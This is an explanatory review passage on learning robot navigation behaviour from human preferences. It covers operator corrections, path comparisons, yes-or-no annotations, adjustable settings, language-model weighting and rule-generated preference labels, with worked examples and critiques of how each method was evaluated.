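With a fixed mixture of the two rewards, researchers must decide how much people's preferences should count before they see what the robot will do. In *Aligning Human Preferences with Baseline Objectives in Reinforcement Learning*, Marta, Holk and colleagues (2023) instead treat the rewards as separate objectives. They first train a policy on the baseline objective, the metric reward that a designer wrote. They then ask people to compare pairs of trajectories, fit a reward model to the answers and train policies that balance the two objectives in different ways. Because the initial policy is already competent, people don't use up comparisons rejecting robots that can't do the task.

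They look for Pareto optimal policies, those for which no other available policy does better on one objective without doing worse on the other. The next table illustrates this with invented scores. Its last three columns give the weighted totals when the preference score has a weight of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.9 and the baseline score has the remaining weight.

| Policy | Baseline score | Preference score | Total at 0.2 | Total at 0.5 | Total at 0.9 |
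|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 2 | 8.4 | 6.0 | 2.8 |
| Balanced | 8 | 6 | 7.6 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| Cautious | 5 | 7 | 5.4 | 6.0 | 6.8 |
| Clumsy | 6 | 5 | 5.8 | 5.5 | 5.1 |

The balanced policy beats the clumsy one on both scores, so the clumsy one is not Pareto optimal, and no weight makes it the best choice. Each of the other three is best at one of the weights, so with a fixed mixture the researchers would get only one of them. With all three, a hospital could use the fast policy for emergency deliveries and the cautious one during visiting hours.

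For social navigation, Marta and colleagues collected real people's preferences in a user study and trained a policy on them. According to *Learning Adaptive Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2024), the method adjusts a social force model that guides the robot to its goal among pedestrians, and can move smoothly between the baseline objective and people's preferences. Collecting preferences for training is different from testing whether people like the resulting robot.

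Marta later argued that a single reward value can't capture most human goals, so methods should handle several objectives. This is plausible for a robot that has to be both prompt and considerate. But somebody still has to choose among the resulting policies, and comparisons between trajectories don't determine whose choice should count.

### Do people judge rewards or decisions?

The Bradley-Terry formula can use any score for a segment. Using the summed reward as the score assumes that people prefer the segment in which more good things and fewer bad things happened. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people pay more attention to how good the decisions were.

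They measure this with regret, the amount of reward that a segment's decisions threw away. When nothing in the scene happens by chance, the regret of a segment is

$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \big[ R + V^*(s_{\text{end}}) \big]$$

Here $R$ is the segment's total reward, and $V^*(s)$ is the most reward the robot could earn from situation $s$ onwards. Regret is zero if the robot made the best possible decisions and positive otherwise.

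Suppose a robot is 10 steps from its goal and loses 1 point per step, so $V^*$ at the start is -10. In one segment, it takes two steps towards the goal and ends up 8 steps away. In another, it takes two steps in the opposite direction and ends up 12 steps away. Both segments have a summed reward of -2, so the standard model predicts that people are equally likely to prefer either. The regrets are

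$$-10 - (-2 - 8) = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad -10 - (-2 - 12) = 4$$

If we replace summed reward with regret in the Bradley-Terry formula, counting lower regret as better, the formula predicts that 98% of people will prefer the robot that moved towards its goal, which is surely closer to the truth.

Knox and colleagues also compare two driving segments. In one, a car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it when the segment ends. In the other, a car starts on course for a crash but escapes with a scrape. The scrape is penalised, so summed reward is higher for the car that is about to crash, even though regret is lower for the car that escaped. Ranking short segments of social navigation by summed reward can lead to the same error. A robot bearing down on a pedestrian may not have been penalised by the end of a segment, while a robot that starts too close and backs off already has been.

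Knox and colleagues tested the idea by collecting people's comparisons in a grid world, a simulated map on which a vehicle moves from square to square. Regret predicted people's choices better than summed reward, and reward models based on regret tended to produce policies that matched the true objective more closely. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite this result as evidence about partial segments, and say it is unclear whether people also use regret when they compare full trajectories.

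The regret and summed-reward models make identical predictions for some pairs of full trajectories. If both trajectories start in the same situation and run to the end of the task, and chance plays no part, then $V^*$ is the same at the start of both and zero at the end, so they differ in regret by exactly as much as they differ in summed reward. De Heuvel and colleagues' pairs roughly meet these conditions, since both trajectories ran from the same start to the same goal past a person who stood still. The objection applies more strongly to FAPL because its 15-second segments could begin and end anywhere.

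Knox and colleagues also prove that the summed-reward model may fail to recover the right reward, even from unlimited answers, if trajectories can differ in length. Navigation runs can usually differ in length, which is the problem behind the dawdling robot. The regret model avoids this because adding a constant to every step's reward also changes $V^*$, and therefore the predictions.

But the regret model also rests on a strong assumption, that people can recognise a good decision. Knox and colleagues expect this to be less true where people have less expertise. A viewer who doesn't know where the robot is heading, or that a doorway ahead is blocked, can't tell which decision was best, but may still know that the robot came too close.

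Regret is also harder to use, because a program must re-estimate $V^*$ whenever the reward model changes. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) accepts that regret fits human preferences better than summed reward does, but notes that summed reward remains attractive because it makes learning simpler and much more research builds on it. The paper proposes designing training and interfaces that lead people to answer in the way the preference model assumes.

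The error may matter less for training than for prediction. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the case where people answer by regret but researchers fit a summed reward. The network then learns something close to the advantage of each movement, which is zero for the best available movement and negative for any other. In the ideal case, a policy that maximises this number still makes the best decisions, but this requires the level of the reward to be right, and comparisons between equally long segments don't determine that level.

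### Adding people's reasons

Both models leave the reward network to guess why a person chose one trajectory. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, let people select reasons such as "safe clearance", "shorter path" or "smoothness" along with their choice. The network has two outputs, a reward for each step and a prediction of the reasons for preferring the whole trajectory. Nayak and colleagues train both outputs at once by minimising

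$$L = L_{\text{preference}} + 0.2\, L_{\text{reason}} + 0.001\, L_{\text{regularisation}}$$

The preference loss is the usual cross-entropy, and the reason loss penalises wrong predictions of the selected reasons. The regularisation term penalises large rewards and sudden changes in reward from one step to the next. Only the reward output trains the policy. The reasons affect the robot indirectly, because both outputs use the same internal features, which have to represent whatever helps the network predict the reasons.

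Nayak and colleagues collected 350 comparisons and trained the network on 90% of them. They added the learned reward to a task reward with a weight of 0.1 or 0.2 and tested the resulting policies in an off-road simulator. Three annotators then chose between matched trajectories without knowing which policy had produced them. The table gives each policy's success rate and how often, on average, the annotators chose its trajectories.

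| Reward model trained on | Success, weight 0.1 | Chosen, weight 0.1 | Success, weight 0.2 | Chosen, weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 66.7% | 33.1% | 65.0% | 23.1% |
| Choices and reasons | 73.3% | 65.4% | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| Choices, regularised | 75.0% | 68.3% | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| Choices and reasons, regularised | 78.3% | 67.2% | 73.3% | 80.0% |

The policy trained on the task reward alone succeeded in 67.5% of runs, so adding people's choices without their reasons did not improve the success rate. Adding reasons roughly doubled or tripled how often the annotators chose the robot. However, regularisation did at least as well without extra input from people, and adding reasons to it made no clear difference to the annotators' choices. The reasons may have helped mainly by reducing overfitting to a small set of comparisons, which regularisation also does. The experiment had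 only three annotators and 350 comparisons, so reasons might still add more on a larger or more varied set.

The simulator contained static obstacles but no pedestrians, so annotators were comparing the robot's clearance from obstacles and the smoothness and length of its path. Their reasons for each choice might be more useful in scenes with pedestrians, where more kinds of fault could explain a single choice. Researchers could also use the reasons to tell when the network lacks an input it needs. For example, if annotators kept selecting "unpredictable" but the network received only one step at a time, more comparisons would not make it good at measuring unpredictability.

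## Tuning with corrections, rankings and adjustable settings

Comparing trajectories is extra work for people, and the robot still needs a round of reinforcement learning afterwards. An operator who supervises a delivery robot, however, already judges its behaviour as part of the job. Whenever the operator takes over, the log records both what the robot was about to do and what the operator did instead. *From Imitation to Alignment* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats each pair as a preference for the operator's action over the robot's, and uses these preferences to tune FlowPilot, a policy that drives robots along city sidewalks.

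### Corrections from an operator

FlowPilot navigates using a single camera and a noisy GPS position. It first learned by imitation, from about 300 hours of video recorded while people drove 281 robots by remote control. It plans four seconds ahead in two stages. A scoring network gives a probability to each of 64 typical paths, called anchors, and a refinement network then adjusts an anchor to fit the scene.

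During tuning, an operator watches the planned path on a screen and takes over with a joystick if it looks unsafe or socially inappropriate. To learn from these corrections, He and colleagues use a direct preference objective, which trains a policy on preferences without a reward model. Rafailov and colleagues introduced the best-known version, direct preference optimization, for language models in 2023. The objective keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but replaces each summed reward with the policy's own log probability:

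$$L = -\ln \sigma\big(\beta\,[\ln \pi(x^+ \mid s) - \ln \pi(x^- \mid s)]\big) \qquad\quad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x^+$ is the operator's path, $x^-$ is the path the policy proposed, $s$ is the situation and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss responds to the difference. FlowPilot's scoring network applies the formula to the anchors nearest to the two paths.

On its own, this objective never stops pushing the two probabilities apart, so a small set of corrections could undo much of what the policy learned from 300 hours of driving. He and colleagues therefore add a penalty for drifting from the original policy, the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

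$$D = \sum_k p(k) \ln \frac{p(k)}{p_0(k)}$$

where $p(k)$ is the tuned policy's probability for anchor $k$ and $p_0(k)$ is the original policy's. The next table uses invented probabilities, with $\beta = 1$ and equal weights on the loss and the penalty. The other 62 anchors keep the remaining 30% throughout.

| Operator's anchor | Policy's anchor | Preference loss | Drift penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
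| 10% (original) | 60% (original) | 1.95 | 0 | 1.95 |
| 35% | 35% | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.94 |
| 60% | 10% | 0.15 | 0.90 | 1.05 |

Without the penalty, training would go past the last row. With it, the even split has the lowest total of the three.

The scoring network lowers the probability of a rejected anchor, but He and colleagues don't train the refinement network to move away from rejected paths. They warn that doing so could make training unstable and damage acceptable paths nearby. A path that passes too close to a pedestrian may differ by only 30 cm from a good one, and training the network to move away from it wouldn't specify how far to move. The refinement network instead learns to reproduce the operator's path, while a separate term pulls the rejected anchor's refined path back towards the anchor's standard shape. The refinement network is also penalized for departing from the original.

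*Performance-Preserving Online Adaptation in Social Navigation via Diffusion Steering* (Nagahisa, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2026) limits drift more strictly. Its navigation policy turns random noise into a movement and stays fixed while a second policy learns to choose the noise. The robot can then adapt to local conventions by selecting among movements that the fixed policy already produces.

He and colleagues report tuning on about 13,000 frames of real and simulated interventions, or about 11 minutes at the original recordings' rate of 20 frames per second. Their simulation tests used larger sets of 46,000 to 91,000 samples per robot, in which a planning program made the corrections. The table shows the results of 300 simulated runs per version on 20 m stretches of sidewalk with obstacles. Robots R1 and R2 have different cameras and dynamics from the robots in the original data.

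| Robot | Version | Success | Collisions | Left the sidewalk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Original | 42% | 43% | 1% |
| R0 | Tuned, no drift penalty | 29% | 50% | 18% |
| R0 | Tuned | 55% | 31% | 14% |
| R1 | Original | 29% | 64% | 7% |
| R1 | Tuned, no drift penalty | 21% | 36% | 39% |
| R1 | Tuned | 44% | 43% | 13% |
| R2 | Original | 24% | 21% | 1% |
| R2 | Tuned, no drift penalty | 26% | 20% | 47% |
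| R2 | Tuned | 35% | 49% | 16% |

The drift penalty made a large difference. Without it, tuning lowered the success rate on two of the three robots. Even with it, the robots left the sidewalk more often after tuning than under the original policy. Collisions more than doubled on R2, perhaps because the original policy ran out of time in about half its runs there, and a stuck robot has fewer chances to hit anything.

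### Fewer takeovers on real sidewalks

He and colleagues also tested the policy on real sidewalks, in eight scenarios with 16 routes totaling about 2.8 km. Their two main measures were the intervention rate (IR), which is the share of the distance driven under human control, and the normalized intervention rate (NIR), which is the number of takeovers divided by the distance travelled. Tuning lowered IR from 0.020 to 0.012 (40.0%) and NIR from 0.073 to 0.035 (52.1%). The share of the distance on which the robot counted as socially compliant rose from 90.4% to 92.8%.

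He and colleagues don't specify the unit of distance for NIR, so it's hard to know how many takeovers they compared. Assuming each version drove every route once, the number fell from about 20 to 10 if the unit is 10 m, but only from two to one if it is 100 m. In a further test of about 17.8 km at dusk and at night, the tuned version again had lower IR and NIR.

Fewer takeovers don't necessarily mean a more considerate robot. He and colleagues designed the tuning partly to fit the policy to one robot's camera and mechanics, and on recorded drives it cut the error in the predicted endpoint by nearly half for the wheeled robot. Some of the improvement on sidewalks may therefore be better steering. IR and NIR count a takeover to avoid a kerb the same as one to avoid a pedestrian, so they can't distinguish better steering from more considerate behaviour.

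The judgement also comes from operators, not pedestrians. An operator is responsible for preventing accidents and sees the scene through the robot's camera. If a pedestrian steps onto the grass to let the robot pass, the operator may see no reason to intervene, so the encounter produces no correction and doesn't count against the robot in the evaluation.

FlowPilot still has trouble in some encounters with people. In a narrow passage with pedestrians and other robots, it stopped repeatedly until someone intervened. At a crossing, it waited as long as a pedestrian stayed nearby.

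### Comparing paths drawn on an image

Operators correct a robot only when something looks wrong, so their corrections contain little information about ordinary driving. *CHOP* (Seneviratne, An and colleagues, 2026) instead uses people's judgments of recorded drives. The recordings come from SCAND, in which people steered robots around a university campus by remote control. Policies usually learn to copy such recordings, but the recorded path may reflect a slow connection or a poor decision by the driver.

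For each camera image, annotators compared four paths drawn on the ground. One was the recorded path, and two were copies of it rotated to the left and right. The fourth was longer or shorter than the recorded path and leaned towards the side an annotator had said the robot should favour. Annotators chose the safer or more appropriate path in each pair, considering clearance from obstacles, collision risk, nearby people or robots, and progress to the goal.

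Each image had four paths, which form six pairs, so 187,920 images gave 1,127,520 comparisons. Six consistent answers amount to only one ranking of the four paths, so the comparisons contain less information than their number suggests. The images also come from at most 124 recorded drives, so many of them probably show nearly the same scene. Eight annotators made the comparisons, two for each scene, and pairs of annotators agreed 79.3% of the time.

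Seneviratne and colleagues used the answers in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the policy learns to copy the path that won the most comparisons. In reward fine-tuning, they fit a reward model to all the pairs and then train the policy to minimise

$$-R(I, \tau) + \beta\, d(\tau, \tau_{\text{ref}})$$

where $R$ is the learned reward for path $\tau$ in image $I$, and $d$ is half the average squared distance between its points and those of the original policy's path $\tau_{\text{ref}}$. The second term serves the same purpose as FlowPilot's drift penalty. The reward model chose the same path as the annotators in 83.0% of new comparisons.

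They tuned three existing policies, GNM, ViNT and OmniVLA, and compared each with a version fine-tuned to copy the recorded paths. On 25 held-out drives, supervised fine-tuning reduced the number of planned paths that came within a robot's width of an obstacle by an average of 49.7%, and reward fine-tuning reduced it by an average of 53.1%.

They also ran 135 trials with a four-legged robot and approaching pedestrians in three indoor settings: an open space, a corridor with glass walls and a narrow passage between desks. Policies trained on the recorded paths succeeded in 9 of 45 runs (20.0%), compared with 22 of 45 (48.9%) after supervised fine-tuning and 25 of 45 (55.6%) after reward fine-tuning. Both kinds of fine-tuning improved substantially on copying the recorded paths, but a difference of three runs is weak evidence that reward fine-tuning is better than supervised fine-tuning. Results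 also varied by policy. For ViNT, supervised fine-tuning slightly raised the average number of collisions and safety interventions per run, from 0.93 to 1.00, while reward fine-tuning eliminated them.

CHOP treats people mainly as obstacles. Annotators could take pedestrians into account, but they saw a path on a still image, which can't show how fast a person is walking or how abruptly the robot will brake. The evaluation measures clearance without distinguishing people from objects such as desks, and the pedestrians in the trials gave no ratings.

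### Ranking actions from yes-or-no answers

The same research group had earlier tried to learn preferences without asking for comparisons. In Seneviratne, An and colleagues' *HALO* (2025), annotators see an image from the robot's camera and the action the human driver took, then answer five questions: whether the robot can turn left, turn right, slow down or speed up, and whether it is in immediate danger or behaving poorly. They labelled about 140,000 frames, but could keep the same answers from frame to frame until the scene changed. The data included about 100 short clips that would have ended in a collision or other unsafe behaviour if the robot had continued.

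A program then ranks a grid of possible actions, each combining a forward speed and a turning speed. The driver's action normally ranks first, and the others rank lower the more they differ from it. The answers adjust how the scores spread across the possible speeds and turns. If an annotator reports danger, a corrective action ranks first instead, usually a slower one with a sharp turn.

HALO fits its reward model to this order with the Plackett-Luce loss, which extends the Bradley-Terry model from pairs to longer rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: the best action from the whole set, then the best of those that remain, and so on. For three actions ranked 1, 2 and 3 with rewards $\theta_1$, $\theta_2$ and $\theta_3$, the probability of the ranking is

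$$P = \frac{e^{\theta_1}}{e^{\theta_1}+e^{\theta_2}+e^{\theta_3}} \times \frac{e^{\theta_2}}{e^{\theta_2}+e^{\theta_3}}$$

and the loss is $-\ln P$. Suppose the ranking is to slow down, keep going and speed up, and the model gives them rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The two fractions are 0.67 and 0.73, so the ranking has a probability of 0.49 and a loss of 0.72. If the rewards were in the opposite order, the probability would be 0.02 and the loss 3.72. Training would then raise the reward for slowing down and lower the one for speeding up.

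This method produces a full ranking from only a few answers, but most of the ranking comes from the program. Nobody compares two actions, and the fact that the robot can turn left doesn't mean it should. None of the five questions mentions people, though a pedestrian in the way could change the answers.

In tests with a wheeled robot, Seneviratne and colleagues compared the learned reward with a hand-written reward based on distance to the goal, distance to obstacles and smoothness. The table shows success rates over ten runs for policies trained on each reward with the same algorithm, and for the dynamic window approach.

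| Scene | HALO reward | Hand-written reward | Dynamic window approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswalk with pedestrians | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| Pavement with pedestrians, low light | 90% | 10% | 100% |
| Glass-walled hallway with pedestrians | 80% | 0% | 0% |

The HALO policy did much better than the policy trained on a hand-written reward, but the classic planner matched or beat it in both outdoor scenes. The planner and the hand-written reward relied on a laser scanner, which often can't detect glass, so the hallway result may be due more to sensors than to preferences. When the HALO reward was used with another training algorithm, success rates were only 10%, 70% and 10%.

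Seneviratne and colleagues also measured how closely the robot's path followed one driven by a person, and the HALO policy was closer than the hand-written one in all three scenes. This is evidence that the policy drives like an operator, but it doesn't measure whether pedestrians like it. In the low-light scene, they observed that the policy tended to pass closer to pedestrians than a planner using the same reward did. The policy could also steer around an obstacle and then turn back into it once the obstacle was out of view, because the reward depends only on the current image.

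### Changing a few settings

Researchers can keep the navigation system and adjust its settings, such as its top speed, instead of retraining a network on preferences. Xiao (2022) describes *Adaptive Planner Parameter Learning*, a family of methods that learn a planner's settings from demonstrations, interventions or people's evaluations.

Choi, Dance and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Adaptation of Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Navigation Skills to Human Preference*, applied the idea to a trained policy with seven settings. Four limit the robot's forward and turning speed and acceleration. The other three are the penalty for a collision or emergency stop, the minimum acceptable time to collision with another moving robot or person, and the penalty for going below that time. The policy receives the settings as an input, and each simulated robot had different random settings in each training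 run. The same network can therefore drive the robot cautiously or quickly without retraining. Overall, its reward was about as high as that of policies trained separately for nine fixed combinations of settings.

The remaining task is to find settings that people like. Choi and colleagues model preferences with the Bradley-Terry formula, but score settings instead of individual steps. A network estimates how good each combination of settings is and how uncertain that estimate is. Each comparison pairs a combination with a high estimate against one with a high sum of estimate and uncertainty, so the search checks promising settings and also tries less familiar ones.

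Three robotics researchers and two user-experience designers made 100 comparisons for a drink-delivery robot in a simulated café. They agreed beforehand that the robot should move at about walking speed, avoid changing direction too often and keep enough distance from people. The search produced a top speed of 1.04 m/s and a minimum time to collision of 3.53 seconds.

The same five people then preferred runs with the tuned settings to runs with random settings in 27 of 30 comparisons in simulation, and in 28 of 30 comparisons of videos from a real café. These results are clear, but random settings are a weak baseline because they could include a top speed of 0.33 m/s or almost no penalty for near-collisions. The tests also don't show that tuning with 100 comparisons works better than setting a walking pace and a generous distance by hand, based on what the participants had agreed on.

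Metrics also influenced the participants' choices. People found it hard to judge speed and distance in the simulation, so the researchers showed them the robot's speed, the shortest time to collision and running scores for progress and safety. The researchers did not show these numbers in the real-world comparisons.

The settings can also change while the robot is driving. PTDRL, by Goldsztejn, Feiner and Brafman (2023), uses reinforcement learning to switch between fixed combinations of settings for a classic planner as the surroundings change. *PTDRLHF* (2025) adds human feedback to PTDRL. In simulation, PTDRLHF kept 20% more clearance from people and obstacles than PTDRL and was only marginally slower. In trials with a physical robot, it did better than the baseline on nearly all subjective measures.

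### Turning a request into weights

People can also tell a robot what they want, but a request such as "keep clear of me" has to be turned into numbers before a policy can use it. Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation*, use language models to translate requests into weights between 0 and 1 on four objectives: efficiency, distance from objects, distance from people and speed. Reaching the goal and avoiding collisions always count, whatever the user asks for.

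The policy builds on one by de Heuvel, Sethuraman and Bennewitz (2024), in *Learning Adaptive Multi-Objective Robot Navigation with Demonstrations*. It receives the weights as an input and practises with many different combinations during training. That earlier policy loses 10 points per step for time and, within 2 m of a person, a further

$$10\left(\frac{2-d}{2-0.3}\right)^2$$

points per step, where $d$ is the distance in metres. At 1 m, this is about 3.5 points. Suppose that the robot can either spend ten steps at 1 m from someone or take a detour that stays 2 m away. If both objectives have a weight of 0.5, and ignoring discounting, the detour is worthwhile only if it adds no more than three steps. With weights of 0.8 for distance and 0.2 for time, it is worthwhile for up to 13 extra steps. At five steps per second, the change in weights raises the acceptable delay from about 0.6 to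 2.6 seconds.

To choose the weights, Sethuraman and colleagues' system first describes the room, its lighting, and the objects and people in view, using a model that interprets images. A language model turns the user's request into a written rule for that context, such as keeping further from people in the kitchen. Another step then combines the stored rules with the current scene to produce the four weights. Users can read and edit the rules, which they can't do with a reward network.

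Twenty-four participants looked at pictures of rooms, wrote down how they would want a robot to move there, and rated the resulting rules and explanations. Rules from the better of two language models averaged 6.35 on a seven-point scale for ease of interpretation. Participants never saw a robot act on their weights, so the ratings measure how well the system worded their requests.

The researchers tested the movement separately, with five runs per condition in an office, a home kitchen and a supermarket. The robot kept farther from people when asked to, at least on these short routes. Its average distance from them increased from 1.01 to 1.25 m in the office, from 1.42 to 2.01 m in the kitchen and from 0.94 to 1.23 m in the supermarket.

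The weights had side effects, though. In the kitchen, a request for efficiency shortened the path from 3.26 to 2.96 m, but the average speed fell from 0.24 to 0.09 m/s. Dividing length by speed suggests that the trip took about 33 seconds instead of 14. The language model may have changed other weights too, since the robot also kept further from people in those runs.

Delay is another problem. Describing a scene took 9.6 seconds on average, and producing new weights took another 3.3. The robot keeps driving with the old weights in the meantime, and at its usual speed in the office it would finish the 2.8 m route in about 12 seconds. If someone walked in halfway, the weights would change too late to affect how the robot drove the route. The image model could also miss a person or report one who isn't there.

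*SoGuDiff* (2026) makes two other criticisms of policies that take weights as an input. They choose one action at a time, and their weights don't separate the requested value from how strongly the robot should follow it. For example, a higher weight on distance makes the robot keep further away, but doesn't set that distance to 1.2 m. SoGuDiff plans short trajectories and has separate controls for the requested value and how strongly to follow it.

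### What each kind of answer can teach

Methods that need less from people generally leave the robot less to learn.

| Method | What people provide | Who judges | What tuning can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowPilot | Takeovers, in a set of about 13,000 frames | Operators | Which path the policy chooses and its shape |
| CHOP | 1.13 million comparisons of drawn paths | Eight annotators | The path the policy plans |
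| HALO | Yes-or-no answers for about 140,000 frames | Annotators | The reward for each action |
| Choi and colleagues | 100 comparisons of simulated runs | Five researchers and designers | Seven settings |
| Sethuraman and colleagues | A written request | The user | Four weights |

A hundred comparisons can be enough to choose seven numbers, but not to teach a network how to interpret camera images. FlowPilot needs relatively few corrections because it could already drive before it received them.

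People might want a robot to wait at a narrow doorway until a pedestrian has come through. FlowPilot could learn this if operators regularly stopped it there. CHOP's annotators could favour waiting only if one of the four paths was short enough to amount to a stop. They could mark two paths as "both bad", but CHOP left those answers out of training, so the policy would learn nothing from a scene where every path was bad. HALO's annotators could say that the robot can slow down, but not that it should let the pedestrian go first.

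Adjustable settings might make the robot slow down near a pedestrian, but there is no setting for waiting at doorways. A user could ask Sethuraman and colleagues' system to wait at doorways, and the system might store the request as a rule, but it would still have to convert that rule into four weights, none of which represents waiting. A narrow set of controls is safer in one way, because a mistaken request can't turn off the collision-avoidance objective.

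Sethuraman and colleagues' users come closest, among the people whose judgments these methods use, to expressing their own preferences, but they may share the kitchen with someone who wants the opposite. When a new request contradicts an existing rule, the system deletes the old rule, so the robot follows whoever spoke last. The researchers suggest that the system should ask before making such a change.

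## Preference labels produced by rules or models

A reward model trains the same way whatever the source of its labels, so some researchers let a program or another model decide which of two behaviours is better. Papers tend to call these labels preference data too, although no person chose between the behaviours. The labels reflect people's wishes only as far as the designers of the program or model guessed those wishes correctly.

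### Why researchers replace human judges

Researchers usually have rules or models produce preference labels because human labeling takes too long. For *Preference Transformer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) compared three-second clips of simulated robots themselves, and 1,000 comparisons for a large maze took them between one and two hours. At that pace, the 1.13 million comparisons behind CHOP would take more than 1,000 hours, while a few thousand would take only an afternoon or two.

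The other reason is that people's answers are inconsistent. *FARPLS* found that people don't always give the same answer to a repeated pair, and different people can interpret the same scene differently. In *SocialNav-SUB* (2025), a benchmark of questions about robots among pedestrians, the average person scored 0.60 on the measure of agreement with other people's answers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that many answers used to train language models aren't preferences, because people answer without holding an opinion or form one on the spot. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a text was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

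A program gives the same answer to the same pair every time, but it can be consistently wrong. Taking the majority answer from several people reduces random errors. If each person has an independent 12% chance of a slip, the majority of three is wrong only about 4% of the time. This doesn't remove a bias they share, and Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency often leans in one direction. A rule would improve on biased people only if its own bias were smaller, and researchers need human judgements to check that.

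### How SPLC labels a pair

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SPLC*, replace the human judge with a fixed rule. Their data come from a simulator in which six pedestrians cross a circle with a radius of 4 m. The recorded robot was mediocre, reaching its goal in 76.2% of runs and colliding in 23.6%. A program draws 2,000 random pairs of 15-step segments from these recordings and labels each pair as follows:

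1. If only one segment contains a collision with a pedestrian, the other wins by 0.9 to 0.1.
2. Otherwise, the segment in which the robot gets closer to its goal wins by 0.7 to 0.3, adjusted by a small shift $\alpha$.
3. If progress is exactly equal, each segment gets 0.5, adjusted by the same shift.

The shift depends on how much of each segment the robot spent in a pedestrian's danger zone:

$$\alpha = 0.1\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{\mu_0 - \mu_1}{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\min}}\right)$$

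Here $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ are the shares of steps in the danger zone, and $\mu_{\max}$ and $\mu_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest values in the dataset. The program subtracts $\alpha$ from the first segment's label and adds it to the second's. The fraction can't exceed 1, so the shift is at most $0.1 \times \tanh(1)$, or about 0.076.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that robot A stops at a doorway to let someone through. It gets 0.3 m closer to its goal and never enters the danger zone. Robot B keeps going, gets 0.9 m closer and spends every step in the danger zone. B's label is $0.7 - 0.076 \approx 0.62$, so B wins. B would get the same label if it had gained only 0.31 m, because the rule ignores the size of the lead.

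The table shows the label for the winning segment in each kind of pair. The last column gives the difference in summed reward, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ for a label of $p$, at which the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that label.

| Winning segment | Label | Reward difference |
|---|---|---|
| No collision, against one with a collision | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| More progress, least time in danger zone against most | 0.78 | 1.24 |
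| More progress, equal time in danger zone | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| More progress, most time in danger zone against least | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Equal progress, least time in danger zone against most | 0.58 | 0.31 |

Closeness decides the label only when two segments tie exactly on progress, which is rare when progress is a measured distance. The rule also compares progress when both segments contain a collision, so a segment in which the robot hits someone can win if the robot gets further. Since the pairs are random, a segment may also win because the area around the robot happened to be empty.

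The learned reward may penalize closeness more than the individual labels do. Consider many pairs in which the robots make nearly equal progress, but one spends the whole segment in the danger zone and the other never enters it. The intruding robot will be slightly ahead in about half of these pairs, with a label of 0.62, and slightly behind in the rest, with a label of 0.22. The average label is 0.42, so a network that doesn't distinguish tiny differences in progress would learn to rank the intruding robot lower. The learned reward could therefore favor giving up a little progress to stay farther from people, though probably not the 0.6 m that separates A from B. Chen and colleagues don't measure this trade-off.

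### SPLC's results

The researchers trained policies with three offline algorithms, IQL, CQL and TD3BC, which learn from recorded steps without new driving. They combined each algorithm with four rewards: a hand-written one, one learned from human comparisons, one designed to tolerate faulty labels, and their own. They then ran each policy through 500 simulated tests. The table gives success rates, with collision rates in brackets.

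| Reward | IQL | CQL | TD3BC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 93.4% (6.2%) | 36.4% (63.6%) | 82.4% (13.0%) |
| Human comparisons | 93.2% (6.8%) | 82.6% (17.4%) | 62.2% (7.0%) |
| Tolerant of faulty labels | 92.2% (7.8%) | 86.2% (13.8%) | 79.0% (12.6%) |
| SPLC | 94.6% (5.4%) | 95.4% (4.6%) | 90.6% (7.4%) |

SPLC leads the human-labelled reward by seven runs in 500 with IQL, which could easily be chance, but its leads with CQL and TD3BC are much too large to be chance. The rule produces a useful training signal for reaching a goal without collisions.

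Chen and colleagues attribute the weaker results of the human-labelled reward to annotators' subjectivity. But they never compare the rule's labels with people's labels for the same pairs, so they haven't measured the bias they describe. They also don't report who labelled the data for this comparison or how many labels it used. For the method, they cite *NaviSTAR* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), in which more than ten supervisors made 5,000 comparisons.

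The tests also suit the rule, since they measure success, collisions, timeouts and travel time. A reward that made the robot wait for people could do worse on these measures even if pedestrians liked it. Such waiting doesn't seem to explain the results with IQL and CQL, where the policies trained from human labels were slightly faster than SPLC's and collided more. With TD3BC, though, the policy trained from human labels collided slightly less than SPLC's and did worse mainly because it timed out in 30.8% of runs. The researchers didn't report time in the danger zone, although their program already computes it for the labels.

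They also ran the IQL version on a TurtleBot4, a small wheeled robot that detected people's legs with a laser scanner. It reached its goal without hitting any of the five pedestrians. They report no results for other policies on this robot and no ratings from the pedestrians. They call the behaviour socially compliant based on their own reading of plotted paths and on the navigation scores.

### Can the model learn more than the rule?

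Chen and colleagues argue that fixed criteria avoid annotators' bias, and that a model trained on whole segments can pick up subtler social behaviour than the criteria describe. The second claim is plausible because their reward model, the network from Kim and colleagues, takes in the preceding steps as well as the current one and learns how much weight to give each. It could learn that heading into a dense group tends to end in a collision or a delay, and reward the robot for turning away early. In one plotted test, the SPLC policy took the emptier side of the crowd, while the other three policies turned into the crowd.

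That kind of foresight also helps pedestrians, but it comes from predicting the rule's own criteria. However many labels the rule produces, they don't reflect whether a robot startled someone or split up a group, unless this also changed collisions, progress or time in the danger zone.

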